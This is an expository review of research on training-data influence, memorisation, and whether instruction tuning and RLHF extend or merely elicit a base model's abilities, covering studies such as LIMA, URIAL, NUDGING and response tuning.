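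$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta), \ell_j(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the training text and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the test text. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, extra training on the first text should lower the loss on the second.

Kreer and colleagues tested this by retraining small image classifiers on many random subsets of a dataset and comparing the resulting losses with the predicted ones. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a very small fine-tuned language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights properly.

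In Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, the method linked individual words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", the numeral 3 and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The words in each pair are different, so this is a second method that detects influence based on meaning. But these pairs are only examples, and Kreer and colleagues did not retrain Pythia-2.8B to confirm the influence.

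Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test in which they knew the right answer. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data with the sentences containing a chosen pattern removed, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". They then compared the models on sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and kept the pairs where only the first model preferred the correct sentence. The removed sentences had evidently taught the first model the pattern, so a good influence method should rank them near the top.

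The scores often picked out relevant training text, but far from always. For each test sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of the top ten training sentences contained the pattern. With the best influence method, the share was up to 86% for phrases such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other patterns, and only 30% for the agreement of words such as "himself". With BM25, an ordinary search method that matches words, the share for "himself" was 100%. For facts about the world, the best influence method reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on another.

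Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France.

Wording mattered a great deal in these models. Negative polarity items are words and phrases such as "anymore" and "at all", which normally need a negative or a question. About 30% of the retrieved sentences with such an item had a different one from the test sentence. For "himself" and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", fewer than 3% on average had a different form. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' finding that small models depend more on shared words, since these models were the size of GPT-2, smaller than any in that study.

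The study gives reason not to read too much into a list of influential texts. Even where Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences had taught the pattern, the scores frequently ranked others above them. A common theme among the top texts for the shutdown exchange therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the theme was responsible. The contrast between small and large models is harder to dismiss, because the same method gave different results on the same exchange.

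### Similar examples in the tuning data

These studies concern pretraining. For instruction tuning, researchers can measure similarity more simply, because they choose the examples themselves.

He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tuned the base model LLaMA-2-7B on 1,600 tasks, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, and tested it on 225 others. In a separate experiment on a different set of tasks, scores on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 examples. The researchers wanted to know which examples produced such early gains.

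They joined each instruction to its answer and computed an embedding of the result. For a training example $a$ and test examples $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they calculated two distances:

$$d_{\text{avg}}(a) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(a, b_j), \qquad d_{\min}(a) = \min_j \big(-\cos(a, b_j)\big)$$

The first is the example's distance from the test set as a whole, and the second is its distance from its nearest neighbour in that set. An example about French grammar could be far from most of the test set but very close to one question in it. He and colleagues combined the two distances into one score and used it to order the training examples.

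When the model trained on the most similar examples first, its loss on the unseen tasks fell fastest and reached the lowest level. Training on the least similar first gave the worst loss, and random order came in between. Another comparison separated the effect of similarity from that of the amount of training. Two runs began with the least similar examples, and after about 950 steps one switched to the most similar. From that point its loss fell below that of the other run, which continued with dissimilar examples.

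He and colleagues also used the KL divergence to compare how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the training and test examples. Unlike some of the embedding distances, this measure of wording had no clear relationship with the loss. Tuning therefore seems to help most with inputs close in meaning to its examples, which fits the coverage claim better than the overlap claim.

The study also suggests that the phrase "unseen task" can be misleading. Ordering individual examples by similarity worked better than ordering whole tasks, so an example from one task can closely match a question from another. A test on tasks absent from tuning may still contain many examples similar to the tuning data.

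He and colleagues conclude that generalisation in instruction tuning is a matter of similarity between individual examples. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that similar examples help more than dissimilar ones. They used the test set to choose the order of training, and they did not test how much a task could differ from the training examples before the model failed. They also measured loss, which can fall because a model has learned the expected format, such as replying with only the number of the right option. They ran the experiments only a few times, on one model.

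### What tuned models reproduce

If a tuned model answers by reworking its tuning examples, it must have stored something from them. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found an easy way to extract such examples. They gave models only the markers that open a user's turn. If these markers appeared mostly in a model's tuning data, the model writes a user's question and then a reply.

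Barbero and colleagues generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public and includes 939,000 examples for supervised tuning. They looked for the tuning example closest to each text and compared two measures of closeness, one based on characters and the other on embeddings.

The character measure starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For texts $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

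$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of characters in $A$. Other researchers have treated a score above 0.9 as approximate memorisation, and by that standard OLMo 2 had memorised almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by characters misses at least nine-tenths of the matches found with embeddings. Changing a few numbers or the layout quickly lowers a character score, and long texts tend to get low scores even when the content is the same. In one example, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$. A tuning example had the same question, the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong options. The character measure gave this pair 0.699, well below the threshold, while the embedding measure gave it 0.986.

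The embedding measure can instead overcount memorisation. Barbero and colleagues set its threshold at 0.95 by reading examples and judging which ones a reasonable person would count as memorised. When they gave the model only the end-of-text marker, the closest matches still averaged 0.857, compared with 0.892 when they also included the marker for the user's turn. High scores are therefore common, and a model that had learned how such arithmetic questions usually look might write something close to a training example without having memorised it.

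Whatever the right count, the generated texts kept much of what made the original data useful for tuning. Barbero and colleagues filtered them and used the remaining texts, about 930,000, to tune the smaller OLMo 2 7B. It performed about as well on most tests as a copy tuned on the original data, but it scored 50% on a test of following precise instructions, against 66% for the copy.

Models trained by reinforcement learning also reproduced their training questions, sometimes word for word. This surprised Barbero and colleagues because the training rewards good answers and does not directly reward predicting the question. The probability of some training questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The model in this experiment had learned from mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the result does not directly concern RLHF.

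Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, studied RLHF itself, using a small Google model that completes computer code. They took more care to separate memory from skill. If a programmer types `range(10`, the obvious next character is a closing bracket, and a model that supplies it need not have memorised anything. They therefore counted an example as memorised only if two conditions held:

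- A model trained on the example reproduced its ending, with edits amounting to no more than a tenth of its length.
- A control model that had not trained on the example failed to do so.

Most examples that the model memorised in supervised tuning stayed memorised after RLHF, perhaps partly because of the KL penalty. The final model rarely reproduced the reward model's training data, which it never trains on directly and which influences it only through scores. It could memorise examples from the reinforcement learning stage, but rarely did. Training directly on human preferences, without a reward model, led to more memorisation than RLHF.

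This low rate for reinforcement learning is compatible with the results from OLMo's mathematical counterpart, because the two studies looked for different text. Pappu and colleagues tested whether the model could complete an example's ending, which reinforcement learning discards, while Barbero and colleagues looked for the questions, which the model reads during training.

RLHF therefore adds few memorised examples but leaves most existing ones in place. A tuned model can still draw on stored examples when an input resembles them. But both studies prompted the models to reproduce training text, using either an empty user turn or the beginning of a training example, so they do not measure how often a model relies on stored examples to answer a new question.

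### When a text counts as seen

To say that a model has gone beyond its training text, researchers need a rule for which texts count as seen. Usually, a text counts as seen if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) with the training data, for some chosen $n$.

No run length works well. With short runs, almost any English sentence counts as seen because it contains a common phrase such as "at the end of the". With long runs, small edits can hide a copy. If someone changes every tenth word of a passage, the new version shares no run of ten words with the original, although nine-tenths of the words are the same.

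Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that this problem arises in practice. They found training texts that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them. In many of these cases, the remaining data contained near-copies, or fragments too short for the n-gram rule to catch. The texts counted as unseen under that rule, so completing them word for word would have looked like generalisation.

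Removing facts from the training text gives a similar result. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a Wikipedia-trained model on 3,221 facts that its training data supported, each linking two names. The model got about 660 of them right. For those facts, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, and usually every sentence that mentioned the rarer name. A new model trained on the remaining text got only 261 of those 660 wrong.

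Some of the other 400 or so probably remained because the filter missed unusual forms of a name. Others may be good guesses, since the model chose from a list of candidates. A model could guess that someone with a Polish surname was born in Poland without training on any text about that person. Such a guess does not require the removed sentences, but it still depends on related text about other people.

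Embeddings catch the near-copies that n-grams miss, but they can also match too much. If the similarity threshold is low enough, almost any sensible question will match something in a corpus of trillions of tokens, which makes the coverage claim impossible to refute. Embeddings can also be close for sentences with different meanings, such as the two about the frog and the fly, so a model could fail on one after training on the other, and the similarity score would not predict the failure.

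Pappu and colleagues' control model lets researchers avoid part of the problem by comparing two models instead of judging similarity. If a model succeeds only when its training data included a certain text, that text made the difference, whatever its wording. For pretraining, this comparison requires retraining a large model, so the largest experiments of this kind use small models or remove data only from the tuning stage.

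## Comparing models before and after tuning, token by token

Several developers release both a base model and its tuned version, so researchers can study what tuning contributes without retraining a large model. They can give both versions the same text and compare the predictions token by token. If the elicitation claim is right, the predictions should differ in few places, and a good prompt should remove most of the difference.

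### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, where "alignment" means tuning a model to act as an assistant. It states that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write the forum quarrels, lists of exam questions and patient explanations found in web text, and tuning makes it favour the explanations.

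If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all in the same helpful style.

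Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller check on prompts unlike the tuning data. They read LIMA's responses to 50 prompts, 43 of which had a training example in a related format. They added 13 prompts to the other seven to get 20 without a related example.

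| Prompts | Excellent | Acceptable | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 test prompts | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 20 prompts in unfamiliar formats | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Six failures out of 50 and four out of 20 are too few to show a real decline, so LIMA seems to have handled formats missing from its tuning data. These formats included stand-up comedy and ordering a pizza, but web text covers both well, so the prompts were out of distribution only for the tuning data.

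Refusals were less reliable. Thirteen of LIMA's training examples were full or partial refusals of harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

The success of so few examples fits the hypothesis but doesn't show what the examples changed in the model. Raters can also favour style over substance, which matters when their preferences are used to test the claim that tuning mostly changes style.

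### Looking up each token in the base model

A more direct test came from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. The researchers sort the base model's candidates for the next token by probability and look up the token that the tuned model chose. Its place in the list is its base rank.

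A token is "unshifted" if its base rank is 1, "marginal" if the rank is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if the rank is 4 or worse.

Suppose someone asks for the smallest breed of dog, and the tuned model answers "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua". The answer resembles an example in Lin and colleagues' paper, but the ranks below are invented:

| Token | Base rank | Category |
|---|---|---|
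| Thank | 40 | Shifted |
| you | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 2 | Marginal |
| ! | 1 | Unshifted |
| The | 3 | Marginal |
| smallest, breed, is, the | 1 each | Unshifted |
| Chihuahua | 1 | Unshifted |

A base model would rarely follow a bare question with "Thank". After that word, "you" is the obvious continuation, and by the end of the sentence the base model predicts the breed's name. Eight of the 11 tokens are unshifted and one is shifted.

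Real answers had similar proportions. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens Llama-2-7b-chat wrote were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. Lin and colleagues also compared three pairs of models of this size and found that 5–7% of tokens were shifted. Two of the tuned models had supervised tuning only, and the third also had RLHF.

Most of the shifted tokens were greetings and pleasantries ("Hello", "Thank"), introductions to lists ("Here are some"), closing reminders ("Remember"), or words used in warnings and refusals ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer, and after about five tokens the average base rank was below 5.

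Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style, and that a prompt might teach it just as well. Their prompting method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three fixed examples before each question. Each example answer begins by engaging with the question, sets out its points in detail, and ends with a summary and any necessary warnings. With this prompt, the base models Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or surpassed their tuned versions on 1,000 varied instructions.

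### Few changed tokens, large changes in behaviour

The token counts are easy to misread because, at every position, the base model continues the tuned model's answer rather than its own. That answer already has the right form. This may partly explain why the difference shrinks later in an answer, since a long stretch of helpful prose is a good prompt for more of it.

The counts also say little about whole answers. If a token has a base rank of 4 or worse, at least three others were at least as probable, so its own probability cannot exceed one quarter. An answer of 200 tokens with 5% shifted has ten such tokens. Even if the base model were certain of all the others, the probability that it would write the whole answer is at most

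$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. The base model might write a different answer that is just as good, so the figure does not prove that it is worse. But two models can agree on 95% of tokens and still produce very different answers.

The label "stylistic" can also cover words that affect more than style. When a user asks for help with a crime, whether the answer begins with "Sure" or "Sorry" may decide whether the user gets that help. Lin and colleagues classify both words as stylistic, yet the choice between them is the kind of behaviour that RLHF is meant to shape.

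In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) showed how much a few tokens can affect an answer. A large base model wrote the answer, but whenever the probability of its top candidate fell below a threshold, a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word before the base model continued. The threshold works because base models tend to be uncertain at the positions where their tuned versions differ from them. In the models they examined, a threshold of one half flagged over 80% of those positions but only 11% of all positions.

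In one problem, 39 girls and four boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model must work out how many do not make the cut. On its own, Llama-2-70b answered 21 without showing any working. When a smaller chat model supplied openings such as "So, let's", the base model worked step by step and reached the correct answer, 17.

The effect was large across 11 benchmarks, and larger still on one of them, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together:

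| Model | Average score | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b, base | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2b, tuned | 55.7% | 4.7% |
| Base model nudged by the small tuned model | 70.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-2-27b, tuned | 74.4% | 82.0% |

Only around 10% of the tokens came from the small model. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore make the difference between failing at a task and mostly succeeding, which undermines the inference that little changes when few tokens change.

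The same result supports the elicitation claim. The small tuned model could hardly do the last-letter task by itself, so most of the skill must have come from the large base model, which only needed steering to use it. Part of the base model's low score may also be due to its prompt, which contained an instruction but no worked examples. Adding examples might have raised the score without a tuned model.

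Tuning can also hinder a skill. In another task, several people either turn a coin over or leave it alone, and the model must work out which side ends facing up. The large tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. The nudged Gemma model scored 42.7%, compared with 11.3% for the fully tuned one.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues' counts do not separate the effects of the different kinds of tuning each model received. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to supervised tuning and reinforcement learning separately. They turned programming problems into everyday stories and trained models to reason through them, either by imitating written solutions or by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

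| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The shares of tokens that supervised tuning shifted are close to those Lin and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens but improved the models at least as much. On Zhang and colleagues' own test, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 41.2% to 44.5% with supervised tuning and to 52.2% with reinforcement learning.

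The shifted words also differed. After supervised tuning, many came from the phrasing of the problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After reinforcement learning, they were more often words used to work out an answer, such as "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning teaches a model much of the surface style of its data, while reinforcement learning makes small changes where they matter for the reasoning. Their evidence for this is word clouds, which cannot show that the shifted words caused the higher scores.

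Reinforcement learning probably shifts few tokens because it trains a model on responses the model wrote itself, so the tokens it rewards were already fairly likely. Base rank also doesn't capture changes in probability that don't reorder the candidates. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and training raises the probability of the right token at each step from 0.90 to 0.99. If the model samples its tokens, its chance of getting all 20 right rises from 12% to 82%, even though every token counts as unshifted.

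The comparison is limited evidence about chat models. The training used checkable rewards, so the figures do not measure the effect of RLHF. Zhang and colleagues call the starting models base models, but these had already been tuned. The 95.1% therefore comes from comparing tuned models before and after further training, not from comparing a true base model with a chat model.

### Reproducing a tuned model's answers with a prompt

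If tuning does not extend a model's generalisation, it should be possible to get the tuned model's answers from its base model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tried this with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether talent can be inherited, and 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better.

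For each question, they drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one most similar to the tuned model's answer. They measured similarity by word overlap, after reducing each word to its stem. For comparison, they measured how similar the tuned model's answers to each question were to one another.

With the best prompt, the Llama 2 base model gave answers almost as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's own answers were to each other. The similarity scores were 0.33 and 0.34 on the open-ended questions, and 0.31 and 0.36 on the disputed topics. Lake and colleagues conclude that current tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can write but does not extend it.

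However, the best prompt included a summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question the base model was about to answer. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write such an answer when given the content, but not that it would have produced that content without the summary. Selecting what to tell a user is part of what tuning is for. Taking the best of five attempts also favoured the base model, because the figure for the tuned model was an average over pairs of its answers.

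Without such hints, the gap was wider. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama 2's answers to the open-ended questions from 1 to 5. The base model scored 3.08 with the question alone and 4.34 with URIAL, a fixed prompt, while the tuned model scored 4.94. The prompt therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that tuning did.

Lake and colleagues also looked for useful information that tuning had suppressed, and found little. The tuned model's answers to a question varied less than the base model's, but each was longer and covered points that the base model had spread across several answers. The tuned model mostly left out unhelpful content. These findings come from fairly small models and two sets of English questions, neither of which tests mathematical reasoning or the refusal of harmful requests.

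### The length of the shortest program

These studies disagree partly because they define "superficial" differently, one by the number of examples, another by the number of changed tokens and a third by what a prompt can do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these definitions on one scale, which is how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well.

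Their measure is the length of a computer program. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

In words, it is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a good language model, a short program may be enough. The hypothesis is then that many tasks are hard without the model but can be reached by a short program that uses it.

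Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three kinds:

- A program can contain a prompt and place it before each question.
- It can contain training examples and tune the model on them first.
- It can contain a small set of extra weights and add them to the model.

They used the model itself to compress prompts and examples, so text the model predicted well added little to the length. Standard software libraries did not count towards the length.

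The programs could be very short. Before adaptation, the study's three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise instructions required larger programs, slightly over a megabyte for the best scores.

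This is good evidence for the elicitation claim. A 545-byte program is too small to contain the rules of arithmetic and the meaning of English sentences, so nearly all the information needed to reach 72.2% must already have been in the weights.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they found brought Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on the mathematics test. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about five million bits (625 kilobytes). For the smaller model SmolLM3, the best score after pretraining took a program of around six gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training (all the tuning that follows pretraining), programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training let someone with only a short prompt get the good scores that pretraining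 had made possible.

Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions, and no program in the study got the pretrained model to scores as high. These gains don't establish the extension claim, because the definition counts tuning as a program too, and the developers' own post-training takes the pretrained model to 82.8% in mathematics. A higher score after tuning can therefore show only that the required program is long, not that the hypothesis is false.

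The models' post-training included the training data for both tests, which may explain some of the drop in program length. The measure also covers only a fixed kind of question. A short program that does well on school mathematics may do badly on other kinds of problems.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

If tuning only teaches a format, its benefits should run out quickly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that they don't. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law,

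$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each case. If $b$ were 5, for example, every doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. Such a curve flattens but doesn't level off within the range of the data.

They then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

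Another experiment casts doubt on preference ratings as evidence for the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's prompt for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. The judge evidently preferred chatty wrong answers to terse correct ones, although it did favour the mathematics copy on the questions with several steps.

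Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can hold even if a few examples don't produce the highest possible score. Their definition includes a performance target because a task can require a much longer program to do very well than to do fairly well. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a single image file, and much longer programs improved the score only slightly.

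The reply shows that rising scores do not refute the hypothesis, but it gives up part of the original claim. If the last 20 points need a great deal of information, tuning that adds those points does more than choose a format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise accepts that much of the gap between base and tuned models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

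Rising scores also don't establish that tuning extends generalisation. Raghavendra and colleagues did not compare their tuned models with base models given the best possible prompt. Their mathematics training and test problems also came from the same collection, so the gains show learning only on familiar kinds of problem.

### How tuning changes the use of information

A model's answers and scores cannot show whether tuning changed what the model represents or only how it uses those representations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined the internals of six base models and their tuned versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were student chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries.

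Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that receive a model's internal activations, to make the same judgement. A probe shows whether the information is present in the model, whatever the model answers. The measure of success for both probes and answers was

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and $z$ converts that probability into standard deviations. Random guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and an AUC of 76% gives a $d'$ of 1. A negative $d'$ means human texts tend to get the higher scores.

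The probes did well, with median $d'$ values of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers often scored close to 0 or below it. Tuning lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average, although the result for a single model and text type often depended on the wording of the question. Where developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, most of the decline came with supervised tuning. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but in all five direct comparisons the tuned model still did worse than its base model.

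Tuning had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly, and tuning fixed their answers. This fits the elicitation claim well, since the base models already contained the information.

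To find where tuning had changed a model, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, and copied internal activations between versions. For the authorship task, the altered weights were in the early layers. From about halfway through the network, copying activations at the question, which followed the text, transferred the change, but copying those at the text did not. Tuning had mainly changed how the model gathered information from the text to answer the question. Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as it applies to the representation of the text. But the change was not limited to the last steps before the output.

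In a final experiment, Laubrock tuned copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and for some copies added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. The additions improved judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. They also affected judgements of chat messages, which were not among the added examples, but made them worse, as the models now tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A probe trained only on news made the same mistake, which suggests that the models relied on cues that identify AI writing in news but indicate human writing in chat.

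## Instruction tuning with the instructions removed or narrowed

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how much tuning changed the model, but not which part of the tuning data caused the change. To find that out, researchers alter the data and tune the base model again. If a model learns to follow instructions from examples that pair them with good responses, it should learn far less when the instructions are missing, misleading or limited to one subject.

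### Better scores on held-out tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google provided some of the best-known early evidence that instruction tuning generalises. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), they rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and used them to tune a base model with 137 billion parameters. They called the tuned model FLAN.

They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or summarisation, and left the cluster they were about to test out of the tuning data. For example, before testing inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference dataset. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because the two kinds of task are similar.

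With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It averaged 56.2% on five inference datasets, against 47.0% for its own base model and about 37% for random guessing. It scored 35.5 BLEU on French-to-English translation, against 7.2 for the base model. But five worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's score to 34.7, so elicitation accounts for nearly all of the gain in translation.

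When Wei and colleagues increased the number of tuning clusters from one to seven, scores on held-out clusters rose, and only the sentiment analysis cluster added little. Writing more instruction templates for each dataset made almost no difference. Varying the tasks therefore mattered more than varying the wording of the instructions, which is not what one would expect from the overlap claim.

The gains also depended on model size. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuning tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Later studies found gains in much smaller models, so the threshold does not apply to instruction tuning in general.

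Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions were necessary. They tuned copies of the model on the same tasks with the instructions removed or replaced by a label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French".

| Prompts in tuning | Prompts in testing | Average over four held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 47.0 |
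| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |

They concluded that instructions are crucial for performance on unseen tasks.

### What random guessing can achieve

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They tuned T5, a model with 770 million weights, on a collection of several hundred tasks and tested it on 119 others. A prompt in this collection contains a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. Kung and Peng altered these in two ways:

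- **Simplified definitions** kept only the list of possible answers. One task asked which of two sentences would make a story incoherent, and its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Tasks with free-form answers lost their definitions entirely.
- **Misleading examples** had the right format but gave the wrong answer for the input.

Models tuned and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those given the full definitions. Misleading examples in the tuning data did little harm with 50 or fewer training examples per task, and only slightly more with 200.

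To explain why tuning helped at all, Kung and Peng compared the model with a program that guesses at random. For each classification task, the program picks from the task's fixed list of answers without using the instruction or the input. If the task is to label a review "positive" or "negative", the program will be right half the time. An untuned model might write another review instead of a label, which counts as wrong.

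| | Answers in a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |

The guessing program matches the tuned model's 30-point gain on unseen tasks without using the instructions, so the gain alone can't show that the tuned model uses them. A rough calculation from the figures suggests that about 47% of the answers in a valid format were correct before tuning and 44% afterwards. The untuned model may have produced valid answers mainly on easier tasks, but there is no sign here that tuning improved anything except the format.

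The result is much weaker for larger models and longer tuning. With 200 examples per task, T5 reached 52%. LLaMA-7B, tuned on the same collection, got 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones, both well above guessing. Kung and Peng also forced models to choose from the valid answers, which removed the effect of format. The score of T0, another instruction-tuned model, then rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. Answers in the wrong format had hidden that T0 was already doing better than guessing.

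Kung and Peng also left the models other ways to work out the task. When they simplified the definitions, the prompts still contained two correct worked examples, and when they made an example misleading, the prompts still contained the definition. FLAN's prompts had no worked examples, so the instruction was usually the only statement of the task. This may be why removing instructions did more harm in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

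The tuned models did use the content of their prompts. Misleading examples at test time lowered every model's scores, especially on analogies such as "soda is to can as water is to what?" Simplifying the task definitions at test time also lowered the scores of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Its score fell by 3.4 points on classification and by 9.6 on free-form tasks, where knowing the list of answers does not help. Kung and Peng did not study RLHF or any model with more than seven billion weights, and they acknowledge that the models may have understood some instructions before tuning.

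### Tuning on responses alone

Free-form requests are a better test of whether a model uses an instruction, because a random answer in the right style would almost always be irrelevant. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from the tuning data, a method they call response tuning, and then tested the model on ordinary requests. They used the standard supervised tuning loss, with an empty string in place of the prompt.

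This kind of training can teach a model what responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting the trained model to produce nonsense.

The tuning data were only the responses from LIMA, the set of about 1,000 examples used to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Another language model then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model tuned on complete LIMA examples, with a correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were rated equally good.

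| Base model | Win rate without tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

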